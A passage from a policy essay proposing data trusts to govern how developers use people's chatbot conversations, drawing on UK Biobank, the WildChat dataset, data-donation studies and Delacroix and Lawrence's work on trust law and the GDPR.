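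UK Biobank, a British charity, is much larger. It holds samples and health data from about 500,000 volunteers, which researchers can apply to use for health research in the public interest. It is not a data trust in Delacroix and Lawrence's sense, because volunteers can't choose between several such bodies or direct how this one negotiates. But it has had to decide what happens when people leave. Volunteers can ask it to stop contacting them, to stop collecting new records, or to stop all further use of their data. It warns them that it cannot remove their data from finished studies.

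A chat trust would have the same difficulty with models that a developer has already trained. Approving requests would also be harder than it is for UK Biobank, because a medical study usually has a stated question and an end date, while a developer may want to use chats to improve a chatbot in many ways at once.

### Conversations that people gave away

Researchers have already collected millions of conversations with users' permission. The best known collection, WildChat, came from two free chatbots that researchers put online, one running on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4 (*WildChat*, 2024). Users didn't need an account. Before typing anything, they had to accept an agreement on how their data would be collected, used and shared, then confirm on a second screen. The researchers recorded the chats, IP addresses and some browser details, and masked personal information before publishing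 the conversations.

This is clearer consent than a training setting that is on by default. But users had to share their chats to get free access to GPT-4, which OpenAI then sold for $20 a month. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests the offer may have attracted people with low incomes, people in countries where ChatGPT was banned, and people testing the limits of what the model would write. Some of them had few other ways to use GPT-4, so their consent was less free than the two screens make it look.

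The largest version, WildChat-4.8M, covers conversations from 2023 to July 2025, and its public release leaves out those flagged as toxic. It is hard to tell how many people took part. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) excluded 3,099 IP addresses that had each produced more than 200 conversations, 677,000 in total, leaving 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses. It also used only conversations from before September 2024 because later data contained huge unexplained spikes.

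The source of a collection also affects its contents. *WildVis* (2024), which describes a tool for exploring such logs, compared WildChat with another public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat had a large group of requests for image-generator prompts and more creative writing, while LMSYS-Chat-1M had a distinct group of chemistry conversations. A trust whose members mostly joined for one reason would hold a similarly skewed collection.

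Masking did not remove everything private. *AI Fiction in the Wild* reports that researchers later found more personal information in WildChat and told its creators, who took steps to delete it. In *Trust No Bot* (2024), Mireshghallah and colleagues found identifying details in requests to translate text or edit code, where people might not expect them. They also found conversations about sexual preferences and drug use, which stay sensitive even after software removes the names.

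Users are easier to identify because the release also includes their country and state and a scrambled version of their IP address, which stays the same from one chat to the next. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) notes that the logs also record the time of each reply to the second. Someone could use these details to link several of a user's chats and then search the text for clues to their identity.

**Data donation.** In this newer method, volunteers export their existing chatbot history, sometimes using the GDPR's right of access, and give it to researchers. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), Dash and colleagues collected exports from 80 ChatGPT users to study what the chatbot's "memory" feature had saved about them. They found that 28% of the memories contained personal data as the GDPR defines it. Donation captures people's ordinary use of a chatbot better than a free research site does,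 but 80 volunteers are far fewer than a developer would want for training.

A volunteer in a donation study can often withdraw before publication. Once a collection is public, though, anyone can download it, and its creators can't recall the copies. A trust should therefore never publish members' conversations, even with their permission, because members who later left couldn't fully withdraw them.

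### A trust for personal accounts

Suppose 100,000 people with personal chatbot accounts, including Ana, form a trust. They elect a panel of members, and the panel appoints five trustees with no ties to a developer. The trust's written terms cover six matters.

Members could give the trustees copies of all their chats or only the power to exercise members' rights. Copies would let the trustees check what a developer wants to use, and would survive if the developer deleted its own. But 100,000 people's private conversations would also attract hackers and lawyers, and an exported history leaves out system prompts and many safety scores. Delacroix and Lawrence allow for a trust in which the data stay where they are and the trustees decide only how others may use them. Leaving the data in place is the better default for chats, though the trust can store copies of the few conversations that a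 member chooses to donate.

The trustees also have to consider Daniel, who never joined. Delacroix and Lawrence discuss the same problem with genetic data, which reveal facts about a person's relatives. They suggest a family trust, in which someone places data for the benefit of others. A chat trust could likewise name people mentioned in members' chats as beneficiaries. The trustees would then have to weigh Daniel's interests alongside Ana's, and he could complain to them without suing her.

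**Training requests.** A developer that wants members' chats goes through five steps:

1. It states what it wants to improve, which chats it needs, who will read them, which user reactions it will reward and when it will delete its copies.
2. The trustees compare the request with the trust's terms and publish a summary for members.
3. An outside tester tries to identify the people in a sample, after the developer has removed names.
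4. Members have two weeks to exclude themselves or particular chats.
5. The trustees approve, refuse or add conditions, and publish their reasons.

If a developer asked for chats about health, the trustees might test 200 of them. This would cost $200 to $800 at the $1 to $4 per attempt that Lermen and colleagues paid for their AI agent. If the tester recognised nine people, the trustees could refuse, or require the developer to write artificial examples based on the chats instead. An approval would cover one purpose, so the developer would have to apply again before using the same chats to make a chatbot more engaging.

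**Urgent access after an incident.** If the chatbot, connected to Ana's email, sends Daniel's medical details to a stranger, an investigator calls the trustee on duty. Within an hour, the trustee tells the developer to stop deleting the relevant logs. Two trustees then have a day to decide which parts the investigator can see, and they tell Ana unless this would harm the investigation. Stopping deletion first protects the evidence without giving anyone immediate access to the text.

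The GDPR already supports part of this. People who need their data for a legal claim can require a company to keep it, even if the company no longer needs it. The developer's agreement with the trust would have to cover other cases, along with the system prompts and tool calls that Ana never sees. The trustees could also represent members in court. When the publishers demanded 20 million ChatGPT conversations, the users had no representative of their own and had to rely on OpenAI.

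Members agree to misuse scanning when they join, and the trustees cannot switch it off. The developer keeps its own short-lived copy of the chats for scanning, because running a customer-held log would be expensive for a small trust. In return, the developer tells the trustees how many members' chats it flagged, how many flags were wrong and how many chats its staff read. The trustees can appeal on behalf of a member who wrongly lost an account.

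The Commission puts the fixed costs of a data intermediary at about €250,000 a year. That would be €2.50 for each of the trust's 100,000 members, but €25 each if only 10,000 people joined. Security, testing and staff on call at night would add to this. The trust shouldn't charge developers for each approval, because that would give trustees a reason to approve requests. Instead, a public body could collect a fixed annual levy from large developers and divide it among trusts by membership. Delacroix and Lawrence also raise the possibility of public funding, on the grounds that trustees would provide a public service, much as doctors do.

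**Leaving after training.** When Ana leaves, the trustees delete any chats she donated and tell developers to remove her chats from their training sets. Models trained before that day keep what they learned, but a developer may not use her chats to train a later version. Each developer therefore has to keep a record of which members' chats it used until the licence ends. If Ana joins a different trust, the new trust takes over her rights and her outstanding complaints. The trust should warn her of all this in its terms before she joins, as UK Biobank does with its volunteers.

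### Whether people can transfer data rights

A legal report for the ODI, which Pinsent Masons helped write, concluded that data cannot be held in trust because they are not property. Delacroix and Lawrence answer that trustees hold rights rather than things. When a solicitor holds a client's money in a bank account, for example, the trust covers the solicitor's right to be paid by the bank.

That deals with the question of property, but the harder problem is whether people can transfer their data rights to a trustee. The GDPR lets people appoint a nonprofit to complain to a regulator or go to court for them, but it does not expressly let them transfer their rights of access, erasure and portability. Delacroix and Lawrence cite an English case in which a court recognised a trust over boxing promoters' non-transferable contracts. The case offers limited support because the promoter who already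 held the contracts became the trustee, whereas Ana would have to transfer her rights to someone else. Delacroix and Lawrence accept that legislators would need to act, and argue that EU law would probably allow a member state to do so.

Until then, trustees could act as Ana's agents and send requests with her signed permission. California's privacy law explicitly allows this, and in 2023 the nonprofit Consumer Reports launched an app that sends such requests for people. An agent can do most of what the chat trust needs, and the trust can promise loyalty in its terms. But developers may insist on checking every member's identity. They might also call thousands of similar requests abusive, especially if the Digital Omnibus gives them more grounds to refuse.

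### The developer still has the original

Trustees who hold rights over the logs but not the logs themselves depend on the developer to respect those rights. If OpenAI trained on Ana's chats after the trustees had refused, the trustees might never find out. They would need the right to send in auditors. They would also need a contract that sets a fixed penalty for each violation, because it is nearly impossible to prove how one chat affected a model.

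A trust would also need bargaining power. A developer with 100 million users loses very little if a trust withdraws 100,000 people's chats, because it can train on everyone else's by default. If the law let developers train only on chats from people who had opted in, the same trust would hold a large share of the usable chats. A data trust therefore works much better alongside an opt-in rule than as a substitute for one.

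### If few people join

Delacroix and Lawrence worry that trusts would mostly attract people who already understand the risks, leaving out those who most need protection. Their mildest remedy is to require large companies to tell users that trusts exist. They also consider assigning anyone who makes no choice to a publicly funded default trust, much as some countries enrol workers in a pension. They are cautious about this because it is paternalistic, and would want frequent reminders and an easy way to opt out.

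If a trust enrolled users by default and could license their chats for training, it would repeat the problem with developers' default settings, since silence would again count as agreement. A default trust would avoid this if it needed a member's explicit permission before approving any training, so that people who ignored it would lose nothing. It could still preserve evidence, challenge mistaken bans and speak for users in court without that permission.

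### If developers win over the trustees

A trustee who is formally bound to be loyal to members could still hope for a job at OpenAI. Trustees would deal with the same few developers every month but never with most members, so they might gradually come to see requests as the developers do. Members could sue or leave, but only if they noticed that trustees were favoring developers.

Published reasons would help them notice. The trust could also limit trustees to one term and bar them from working for a developer for two years afterwards. Jersey's law requires each foundation to have a guardian who oversees the council that runs it. The trust could have a similar guardian, paid from public funds, who checks a random sample of the trustees' approvals. Delacroix and Lawrence point out that even a strict duty is of little use if the trustees can't afford to compensate the people they harm, so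 the trust would also need insurance.

### Decisions that cannot wait

Members can agree in advance to scanning for ordinary monitoring, but new attacks may require measures they haven't agreed to. For example, a developer might discover a new kind of fraud and want to keep members' logs for 60 days instead of 30. A two-week consultation would be too slow, because the oldest logs would be deleted before it ended.

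The trust's terms could let the developer extend retention immediately in such cases, as long as it tells the duty trustee why within 24 hours. The extension would lapse after 14 days unless the trustees renewed it, and the developer could not use the extra logs for anything else. A developer might still exaggerate an emergency to keep more data. The trustees could discourage this by publishing how often each developer used the power and how often it found the threat it had described.
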